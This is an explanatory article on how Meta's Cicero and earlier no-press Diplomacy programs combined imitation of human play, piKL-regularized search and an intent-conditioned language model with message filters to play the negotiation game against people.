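# Cicero: How a Small Language Model with a Planner Played Diplomacy against People

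## The game of Diplomacy and the ideas needed to follow its artificial players

Cicero is a computer program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven people bargain in private and then move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, built it and entered it anonymously in an online league in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it scored more than double the average of its human opponents over 40 games. Cicero combined a language model, which writes text by predicting what comes next, with a planner, which estimates what the other players will do and chooses moves in response.

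Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. The game has no dice or cards, and chance enters only when the players draw lots for their countries.

### Armies, promises and orders

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center held. Russia starts with four centers and the others with three each, and the remaining twelve are unowned. A player captures a center by having a unit in it at the end of a Fall turn. Whoever reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

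Every turn begins with talks, and at a physical table the players have about 15 minutes to plan, threaten or gossip in groups of two or three. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players "may say anything they wish" during the talks, and neither spoken nor written agreements bind them.

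A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit's move or defense. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. All units are equally strong and a region holds only one, so an attack succeeds only if it has more support than the defense. Suppose Germany has an army in Burgundy, in eastern France, and France wants to force it out. The first two rows below follow an example in the rulebook, and the other two extend it.

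| Orders | Strength, attack against defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The French army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy; the German army in Burgundy holds | 1 against 1 | Nothing moves |
| The same, and the French army in Gascony supports the move | 2 against 1 | France takes Burgundy; the German army must retreat or disband |
| The same, and a German army in Munich supports Burgundy | 2 against 2 | Nothing moves |
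| The same, and an English army in Belgium supports the French move | 3 against 2 | France takes Burgundy |

A unit attacking alone cannot dislodge a defender, and a defender with a second unit nearby can match a supported attack. In the last row, England decides the outcome, although it is not fighting for itself. France therefore has to offer England something, perhaps help against Germany next year, and Germany has good reason to make a better offer. Most players cannot make progress without such deals, because each starts with only three or four units and has neighbors on several sides.

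The bargain also has to be exact. A support order names the unit it helps and that unit's destination, so England's order has no effect if France sends the army from Gascony instead. Germany can cancel the English support by attacking Belgium, from the Ruhr for instance, even if that attack fails. England may also agree to everything and then write "hold". France finds out only when the orders are revealed, and by then two French armies have used their turn on a failed attack. Such deception is ordinary play in the rulebook, whose example of a stationary unit blocking those behind it involves a Russian player who promised to leave Prussia but lied and stayed. Players use "stab" to mean an attack on someone who believed the attacker was an ally.

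This ordinary form of the game, with private negotiation, is called Press. In the no-press variant, players submit only orders, but they can still use them to communicate a little. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit unasked. Some sites also accept impossible orders, which players use as messages. For example, Russia may order an army in St. Petersburg to support an English army's move from Paris to London. The order can't be carried out, but France may read it as a suggestion to attack England. Researchers worked on no-press first because it let them leave language aside.

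### How a game without a winner is scored

Many games stop before anyone has 18 centers, because the survivors agree to a draw or because time runs out. Of the recorded human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, 60.1% were draws. Players then need a way to divide the points, and the choice affects how they play. Under draw-size scoring all survivors share equally, so five survivors get 20% each however lopsided the map. Meta's researchers mostly used sum-of-squares scoring, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, write as

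score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²),

where *C*ᵢ is the number of centers that player *i* holds. Take a game that ends with two players eliminated and the other five on 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers. The squares add up to 250, and the leader gets 100/250, or 40%. The right-hand half of the table gives the outcome if the two weakest players had first joined forces and taken one center each from the leader.

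| Centers | Square | Score | Centers after the joint attack | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 40.0% | 8 | 27.1% |
| 8 | 64 | 25.6% | 8 | 27.1% |
| 6 | 36 | 14.4% | 6 | 15.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 10.0% | 6 | 15.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 10.0% | 6 | 15.3% |

Squaring the center counts favors larger powers, since ten centers earn four times as many points as five. *Tournament Scoring Part 4 Supply Centre* (2020), a blog post that favors the system, still argues that it exaggerates small gaps between powers. The formula doesn't apply to an outright win, which earns 100%. A player on 17 centers whose two remaining rivals hold 9 and 8 would get 67% if the game stopped there, but with one more center would win and leave the rivals with nothing. This is one reason players so often combine against whoever is ahead.

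Seven equally good players should each average one seventh of the points, about 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any result in the game. A player's expected score from a given position is their share of the points, averaged over the ways the game might continue.

### Why the methods that won at chess were not enough

The scores always add up to 100%, so Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the others lose between them. Chess, Go and two-player poker are also zero-sum, but their players have no reason to cooperate, since anything good for one is equally bad for the other. With seven players, two can gain together at the expense of a third, as the two weakest did in the table. Gray and colleagues call cooperation "almost essential" to victory, even though only one player can win.

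Programs owe much of their success at two-player games to self-play. A program repeatedly plays copies of itself and adjusts its policy, the probability of each action it might take in a given situation, to favor choices that brought better results. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a copy can exploit a policy that favors rock. A sound training method removes such habits until the program plays each sign a third of the time. That policy breaks even on average against any opponent, including those it has never played.

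Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the general result. In a two-player zero-sum game, well-designed self-play converges to a minimax equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies each of which makes its own worst case as good as possible. If the game is balanced, a player who follows such a policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In principle, self-play could solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. (The promise is only of not losing. A minimax policy may well win less from a weak opponent than a policy designed to exploit that opponent's mistakes.)

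This does not hold in a seven-player game, where two opponents can combine against a player who has made no mistake. Self-play still tends to settle on an equilibrium in the wider sense, meaning a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. But a game with room for cooperation can have many equilibria, and policies from different equilibria do not work well together. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten simulated drivers to reach their goals on a grid. Some groups learned to keep to one side of the road and some to the other. Drivers did well within their own group but worse among partners from a group that kept to the opposite side. More training would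 not have helped, because nothing in the game favors one side, but it did help to give a driver a small number of observed moves from the group it was about to join.

Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English. Human Diplomacy also has many smaller conventions. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces sample messages that experts wrote for Cicero. In one, Austria offers Germany an agreement to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia as "DMZs", demilitarized zones that neither side enters. A self-taught program might develop a similar arrangement, but its training would give it no basis for predicting this one.

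Evidence suggests that the problem arises even when players cannot talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that plays on its own) entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, six copies of it easily beat a single agent trained on human games, but one copy did poorly against six such agents. Those agents imitated people, so the result was only indirect evidence of how the self-play agent would have done with people, and the researchers concluded only that self-play alone "may be insufficient". The number of players does not fully explain the poor result, since self-play has worked well in six-player poker, where players have little to gain from helping one another.

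Diplomacy is also hard because each turn offers so many possible moves. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player must choose orders for all units at once, so ten units allow about 26¹⁰ combinations, or 140 trillion. Late in the game the number often exceeds 10²⁰, whereas chess, Go and poker offer at most thousands of choices at a time. A program cannot examine them all, so it needs a way to pick out the few worth considering.

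In imitation learning, a program learns from records of human games to predict what a person would do in each position. The resulting policy follows human conventions and avoids absurd moves, but it also copies human mistakes. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, such programs have been weaker than the people they imitate. To do better, a program has to look ahead and compare moves by their consequences. Playing every line out to the end would take far too long, so it stops after a turn or so and uses a value function, a learned estimate of each player's expected score from the position on the board. A good value function considers more than the number of centers each player holds, so it can rate a leader with 10 centers below 40% if the neighbors are in a position to attack.

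Imitating human play keeps a program intelligible to people, and self-play with lookahead makes it strong, but each tends to undo the benefit of the other. Meta addressed this with a planning method called piKL, which aims for a high expected score while penalizing departures from predicted human play.

### Language models and their size

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word from what came before. It can write whole messages by predicting repeatedly. Its predictions depend on parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion of them. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of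 text. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report. Training Cicero's language model took far less compute. The figure of 2.7 billion parameters excludes the planner, which had its own networks and did a good deal of calculation during each game.

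Cicero's record raises two questions. The first is whether it broke its word. Anyone can compare a promise with the orders that followed, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the promise was insincere, because sincere players also change their plans before the turn ends. The second is what Cicero's small size shows. Skill at bargaining and strategy may need much less computation than the leading models use, or Cicero's skill may have come from its planner and the records of human play, and be of little use outside Diplomacy.

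## Agents that played without speaking, 2019 to 2022

Cicero's planner built on three years of work on no-press Diplomacy. Researchers began with programs that imitated human players, then added lookahead, then tried training programs without human games, and then developed piKL.

### Copying human players

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 online games and trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the orders people gave. Players had negotiated in about two thirds of these games, but the data did not include their messages. DipNet takes in the position on the board and the previous turn's orders, which indicate who has been helping or attacking whom. It writes one order at a time, moving across the map so that neighboring units come in succession. Each order depends on those already written, because otherwise a unit might support a move that its neighbor never makes.

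When DipNet was given the player's real orders for the earlier units, it predicted the next order correctly 61.3% of the time. When it had to rely on its own predictions for those units, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, and it got a player's whole set of orders right 23.5% of the time. No model could score perfectly, because two people in the same position often choose different orders. DipNet was much stronger than Albert, the best of the older programs that followed hand-written rules. One DipNet playing against six Alberts won 28.9% of its games outright, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8%.

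Paquette and colleagues then continued DipNet's training with self-play. Its overall rating hardly changed, but its cooperation got worse. They looked at orders supporting another player's unit, and counted a support as effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. In games among copies of the imitating version, 10.2% of these supports were effective. After self-play the share was 5.3%, although the agents gave such support more often. (People managed 7.7% in no-press games and 23.6% when they could negotiate, which gives some idea of what talking is worth.)

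Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) had more success with self-play. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, they trained agents to respond well to their own earlier policies, using a method meant to limit drift from human conventions. These agents were stronger than agents trained only by imitation, but weaker than agents that looked ahead during play.

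### Looking one turn ahead

Gray and colleagues built the first of those, SearchBot. It starts from an imitation policy trained on 46,148 games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn it lists the most probable actions for every player, usually five per unit, so twenty for a player with four units. To judge a combination of actions, it simulates two or three rounds of movement with everyone following the imitation policy, then applies a value function learned from human games.

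SearchBot chooses among the candidates by regret matching, a method that had already worked in poker. The program simulates the same turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it calculates how much more each player would have earned from each candidate action than from their current policy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. In the next simulation, each player picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so actions that would have done well become more common. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. That guarantee doesn't extend to seven players, but in tests on Diplomacy positions the policies still came close to an equilibrium. A turn took between 2 and 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

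This short lookahead helped far more than better imitation did. Against six DipNets, where an equally strong player would score 14.3%, Gray and colleagues' improved imitation policy scored 20.2% and SearchBot scored 51.1%. In 116 anonymous games against people on the website webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged 26.6%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. The researchers kept fixing and improving the agent during the three months of games, so these results come from successive versions.

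Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program. The experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the improved imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot, over 35 games each. All their points against SearchBot came from games as France.

Late in the game, when one power was about to win and the others needed to unite against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it should have joined. One cause was that its list of candidate actions might not include any that could stop the leader. Its model of other players was also unreliable. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed some of its games, called an attack it made on Vienna while playing Italy "just wrong against human players".

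A search that Gray and colleagues published for the opening turn suggests how this could happen. The imitation policy gave a 62% chance that Turkey would move its army in Smyrna to Constantinople, behind another army leaving for Bulgaria. The search reduced that chance to 3%. It shifted toward sending the Smyrna army to Armenia, near Russia, because the estimated share of the points was 13.8% for that opening and 12.8% for the Constantinople one. SearchBot used the same calculation to choose its own moves and to predict those of other players. The result may be sound advice for Turkey, but it is a poor forecast of what a human playing Turkey will do.

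### Learning without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, from random networks using only self-play. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium by regret matching, as SearchBot does. The value function then learns to predict the expected scores in that equilibrium, and another network learns to propose the actions used in it.

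Without human games to suggest candidate actions, training can easily miss the good ones. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which France does well unless Austria plays one of the only two actions that dislodge a French unit in Tyrolia. Random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes an action that already looks good, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and adds the best variation to its candidates if it improves on the current equilibrium.

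The researchers tested DORA in France against Austria, a popular variant with the usual map and rules but only two players. Its opponents were leading players of the variant, who could practice against it first. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is the harder side. (Its strongest design had 24.8 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the number in Cicero's language model.)

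Cooperation is useless with only one opponent, as in chess, so DORA did not need to account for human habits. Its policy only approximated an equilibrium, and a program trained to exploit it scored 90.5% against it. But people did not find its weaknesses, even with practice.

The seven-player results were very different. In each row of the table, one agent plays six copies of another.

| The single agent | Its six opponents | Score of the single agent |
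|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the other run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The two training runs of DORA differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need for exact coordination, and weak tactics would not easily explain it. Suppose Germany and Austria would both gain by driving Russia out of Warsaw. Germany can attack with Austrian support, or Austria can attack with German support, and either arrangement is stable once both players expect it. If both attack, or both only offer support, Russia stays where it is. Self-play can settle on either arrangement, just as the simulated drivers could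 settle on either side of the road.

Starting from human games helped a lot, judging by the 36.3% against SearchBot. The best version came from keeping the imitation policy's proposals fixed throughout self-play and stopping the training early. Even so, its policy matched only 37.8% of the orders people gave in a set of test games, and DORA's matched 29.1%.

### piKL: a penalty for departing from human play

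Those two percentages come from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, who introduced piKL. The method still looks for an equilibrium, but it assumes that every player wants two things, a high expected score and a policy close to what humans would do. The second is represented by an anchor policy, learned from human games by imitation. In symbols, player *i* tries to maximize

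*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, *u*ᵢ is the expected score, and τᵢ is the anchor policy. The anchor strength λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under the policy to its probability under the anchor. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as a player relies more on actions that people rarely choose. The penalty would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to an action that has zero probability under the anchor.

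Suppose a player has two possible actions. One has an expected score of 0.20, but the anchor gives it a probability of only 0.2. The other has an expected score of 0.15, and people choose it 80% of the time. With λ at 0.03, three possible policies compare as follows.

| Probability of the better action | Expected score | KL divergence | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the anchor | 0.1600 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
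| 57% | 0.1785 | 0.33 | 0.0099 | 0.1686 |
| 100% | 0.2000 | 1.61 | 0.0483 | 0.1517 |

Always choosing the better action brings the highest score but the lowest utility. The best compromise is 57%, and piKL finds it without trying out policies one by one. It gives each action *a* the weight

τᵢ(*a*) · exp(*Q*ᵢ(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the action's expected score against the current predictions for the other players, and then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the example the weights are 0.2 × exp(0.20/0.03), about 157, and 0.8 × exp(0.15/0.03), about 119. The first is 57% of the total.

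The formula depends only on the difference between the two values, which is 0.05. The anchor's odds on the better action are 1 to 4, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.05/λ).

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 5.3 | 57% |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | nearly 100% |

When λ is large, piKL predicts that the player will do what people usually do; when λ is small, it predicts the highest-scoring action. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the method reduces to an older model from economics, the quantal response equilibrium, in which people make larger mistakes less often.

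An action's value depends on what the other players do, and their best choices depend on this player in turn, so piKL repeats the calculation for everyone. On iteration *t* it computes new policies from the formula above and mixes them into its earlier predictions:

πᵗ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) · πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/*t*) · (the new policy).

The second calculation thus counts for a half and the tenth for a tenth, which makes the prediction a plain average of all the policies computed so far. Suppose the first iteration gives the better action 57%, as above. The neighbors then adjust their defense, and its value drops to 0.15, the same as the alternative. The formula now returns the anchor's 20%, and the average of the two is 38%. Without averaging, the players could chase one another's latest move indefinitely, as in rock-paper-scissors. Bakhtin and colleagues, whose Cicero paper gives the update in this form,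 state that the averaged policies converge to an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. (The original version samples one action per player in each iteration, and its formula approaches this one as the iterations accumulate.)

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on 226 human no-press games and in matches against six copies of the anchor policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human orders. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent stronger, at least against opponents that imitated people. In chess and Go, a related method predicted strong players' moves better than imitation alone. One likely reason is that strong players look ahead, which a policy that only copies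 their moves captures badly.

### Imitators and maximizers

Using a single λ means assuming that everyone strikes the same balance between habit and calculation. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values. In each iteration, every player draws a λ at random and follows the corresponding policy. The researchers suggest thinking of each value as a type of player. The higher the λ, the more closely a player follows usual human play instead of going for the best score. An opponent's type is unknown, so the prediction has to allow for every type.

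During play, the possible values of λ were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely. In the two-action example, the player chooses the better action with probability 100%, 100%, 97% and 29% at these values, for an average of 82%. A single λ of about 0.017 would give the same average, but the two methods predict different rates of blunders. If the action people usually choose were worth nothing instead of 0.15, the chance that the player still chooses it would be 0.004%, or once in 25,000 turns, with the single λ, but about 9% with the mixture, because a quarter of the assumed players are largely imitators. An agent using the single λ would therefore almost never prepare for an ordinary human mistake.

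Assuming that everyone plays as the imitation policy predicts would be the opposite error, because a program that plays only the best reply to that policy relies on blunders that capable players seldom make.

The agent draws λ from the population's full range when predicting everyone's policies, but chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001, close to pure score maximizing. Its opponents cannot know which λ it uses, so they should respond as they would to an ordinary player. On the first turn, the agent uses higher values to vary its openings and keep them closer to human ones.

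### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues also used this distributional version of piKL in self-play. The training followed DORA's, except that piKL replaced regret matching and the anchor policy stayed fixed, so the agent could not drift far from human conventions however long it trained. The training improved the value function too. A value function learned from imitation estimates results for players who blunder as the imitation policy does, so it misjudges positions that a careful player can hold. The new one estimated results for players with a human style who made fewer mistakes.

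The resulting agent, Diplodocus, had two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, which stayed closer to human play, with 0.01 and 0.1. In games among a varied pool of programs, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. DORA scored 13% in the same kind of test and SearchBot 7%.

The researchers then arranged a 200-game tournament against 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled, and all players were anonymous. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid participants by the hour, not by result. Players had five minutes for each turn. To keep games to a few hours without a predictable last turn, each game had a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each game year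 from 1909 to 1912, and 40% from 1913.

Four programs played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had learned to play as well as possible against the imitation policy. The table ranks the 43 participants with at least five games by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the power each player drew.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
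| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played only one game and the other only two. The standard errors are too large to tell whether Diplodocus was better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that it played at least as well as the experts taking part. The contractor running the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

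DORA's result is more informative because it was the first direct test of the from-scratch approach against people in the seven-player game. DORA scored about half as much as Diplodocus, although the two trained in much the same way apart from the human anchor. Three expert players reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which, and their comments fit the explanation that DORA's conventions didn't match people's. One wrote that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another thought it tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for their wish for revenge.

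All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with. Two picked Diplodocus-Low as the strongest, while the third called it "very weak" and picked Diplodocus-High. One of the two who picked Diplodocus-Low found Diplodocus-High tactically excellent but barely cooperative, and warned that this style would not work in games with negotiation.

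piKL itself carried over to games with negotiation, where Cicero used it to predict the other players one at a time, each paired with Cicero itself. It has also remained useful in no-press play: Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a general language model on action values computed with piKL, and it outperformed Cicero's no-press play with an estimated 1.5% of the training data.

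## How Cicero joined a language model to a planner

In games with negotiation, a player has to predict what the others will do from both what they say and the state of the board, and has to persuade them. Cicero's designers divided this task between a planner, which supplied orders, and a language model, which they trained to write messages about a given set of orders. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, call the planned orders behind a message its intent.

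### From the board to a message

In one of the paper's illustrations, England and France discuss the English Channel. Suppose Cicero is England and has proposed a "bounce", in which both powers order a unit into the Channel so that neither gets in. France refuses because its fleet in Brest must go to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Cicero produces its answer in six steps.

1. The anchor policy, which now takes in Cicero's conversations as well as the board and recent orders, predicts what each player would do.
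2. The planner refines those predictions with piKL, then selects Cicero's own orders. England's fleet in London will go to the North Sea.
3. Cicero combines its own orders with a set of orders for France, including the move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic. Together they form the intent.
4. The language model takes in the intent, the board and the conversation, and writes several candidate messages.
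5. Filters remove candidates that look like nonsense, contradict the plan or would probably hurt Cicero's position.
6. Cicero sends one of the remaining messages, telling France that it will move to the North Sea instead.

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders from its latest plan. Its league games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, so the researchers ran a separate process for each conversation, which started over only when that conversation's partner wrote. Otherwise, frequent messages from six players might have kept Cicero from ever finishing a reply. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that, with this setup, a message could be slightly out of date with respect to the other conversations.

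Another network, trained on the timing of human messages, determines whether Cicero writes to a player. In 59 test situations, it agreed with annotators 92% of the time on whether to reply. But if Cicero had copied average players, it would have sent too few messages, since the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many per turn as the average. The researchers therefore added two rules. In the first two years of a game, Cicero tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to any player whose help is part of its plan, through support, a convoy or a joint attack.

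### Training a language model to write about planned orders

The language model began as R2C2, a general model with 2.7 billion parameters. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) introduced R2C2 for a chatbot that searches the web. R2C2 learned by restoring damaged text, using 1.5 billion examples from Reddit discussions and about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from other sources.

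Meta's researchers then trained it on Diplomacy. The website webDiplomacy gave them 125,261 games with personal information removed, and 40,408 of these included conversations, with a total of 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict each message from the board, the order history and all the messages the sender had exchanged with the other six players. It also received the sender's rating from 1 to 5. During play the researchers always set this to 5, the rating for roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model would imitate the better ones.

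With only this training, the model would write what a good player might write. It could propose a deal that the planner rates as harmful, or announce moves that Cicero isn't going to make. To learn to follow a plan, it needed messages paired with the orders they were about, which the game records don't contain. The orders the two players finally gave are a poor substitute, because a player may have lied or changed plans after a later message. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore defined a message's intent as the orders that sender and recipient would most likely give if nobody wrote anything more.

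For example, England offers to have its North Sea fleet support a French army in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The intent of England's first message is to support the army in Belgium, and the intent of its second is to support the move to Holland, though the fleet will carry out at most one of these.

The researchers trained another network to supply the labels. For each message, it predicted the two players' orders from the conversation up to that point. They improved it in three ways:

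| Labeling method | Labels containing the correct orders |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 77% |
| Starting from a network that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Also adding invented messages in which both players confirm their orders | 93% |
| Also leaving out the turns most likely to involve lying | 97% |

The invented messages made the network treat each proposal as accepted. To find lies, the researchers calculated how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn, given what a player had said and then done. They removed the 5% of turns where a complaint was most likely, so nobody had to label lies by hand. The test covered 194 messages that the researchers had matched with orders, such as a request to move from Munich to Burgundy, so it provides little evidence about vaguer messages.

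Training on these labels taught the language model to write different messages for different plans. In one position, Cicero, playing England, could convoy an army to Belgium or Norway. When its intent was to move to Belgium, it asked France to support the move. When its intent was to move to Norway and help France, it offered to support France into Belgium.

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

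| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Information about the board accounts for most of the improvement in the first column. Adding intents mattered more for the second, reducing the number of messages inconsistent with the plan from 21 to 9. "High quality" meant notably good for an average human player. The raters were co-authors who had chosen the situations because they were interesting, but they did not know which version had written which message. Even with intents, about one message in eight contradicted the board.

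The model had no earlier conversation to build on when it wrote opening messages, so the researchers inserted two messages written by experts into its input, as though Cicero had just sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, participants preferred the message written with these examples 73% of the time.

### Choosing what to ask for

An intent contains orders for both Cicero and the recipient of its message. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to give. The recipient's orders must be ones that the recipient might accept, that a person might bring up at this point, and that would help Cicero.

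Cicero checks the possible orders against two predictions. One is the planner's forecast of what the recipient will do. The other comes from a network that learned which orders people tend to discuss at a given point in a conversation. A set of orders qualifies if, in both predictions, it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely set. Cicero chooses the qualifying set with the highest expected score for itself. If none qualifies, it uses the set people would be most likely to discuss.

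Suppose that Cicero is England and is about to write to France. The numbers in this example are invented.

| French orders | Planner's forecast | Likelihood that people would discuss them | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Germany from Burgundy | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Support England into Belgium | 20% | 25% | 17% |
| Support England into Holland | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| Leave Brest undefended | 1% | 10% | 21% |

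The cutoffs are 5% in the first prediction and 6% in the second. An undefended Brest would suit England best, but France is very unlikely to agree. Support into Holland is ruled out because people would hardly ever suggest it at this point, and the language model writes less reliably about unusual proposals. Of the two remaining options, Cicero chooses to ask for support into Belgium.

The planner's forecast allows for both imitators and maximizers, so Cicero can propose orders either because the recipient is likely to give them anyway or because they would benefit the recipient. Its proposals therefore often suit both sides, although the calculation gives no weight to the other player's score in itself.

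The intent also includes likely orders for later turns, up to the next round of movement, so that the model can discuss them. These orders come from the network that predicts what people discuss. Cicero does no further planning for them because the later position is too uncertain to justify the extra time.

### Filtering out nonsense

Language models produce contradictions and made-up facts, and an ally in Diplomacy who receives a nonsensical message may look for a better partner. Each message also becomes part of the input for the next, so one mistake tends to lead to more. Cicero therefore passes every candidate message through 16 classifiers trained to distinguish human messages from faulty ones.

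The researchers produced the faulty messages themselves. They changed place names, for instance from Paris to Picardy. They deleted earlier messages from a conversation so that a genuine reply no longer made sense. They also blanked out half the words of a message and had a weaker model fill the gaps without access to the board or the conversation, which produced fluent sentences with wrong details. They added extra examples to target the language model's weaknesses in explaining its moves, handling negation, and counting, where it was often off by one or two.

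Each classifier estimates the probability that a message is faulty, and Cicero rejects the message if any estimate exceeds that classifier's threshold. To set the thresholds, the researchers used 1,448 messages from development games, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. At the chosen thresholds, the filter caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all messages. By these figures, it also rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages, and nonsense fell from 24% of messages before filtering to about 6% of those that passed. Rejecting a good message only causes a delay, because the model can write another. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense, and in the league games it rejected 53% of the candidates.

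Brown and colleagues found that filtering shifted messages only slightly toward bland replies such as "ok", which a strict filter might favor because they are seldom wrong. Filtering reduced the median message length by 7.3%.

Simpler rules also stop Cicero from repeating a message word for word within a turn, or sending two very short messages in a row to the same player. Another rule blocks about 100 expressions, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because people often chat about such things but Cicero has no information about them. Other filters compare messages with Cicero's plan and estimate their effect on its expected score.

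Some contradictions still got through. In a game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move an army from Apulia to Venice. It later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice", and Italy replied that Cicero had suggested it.

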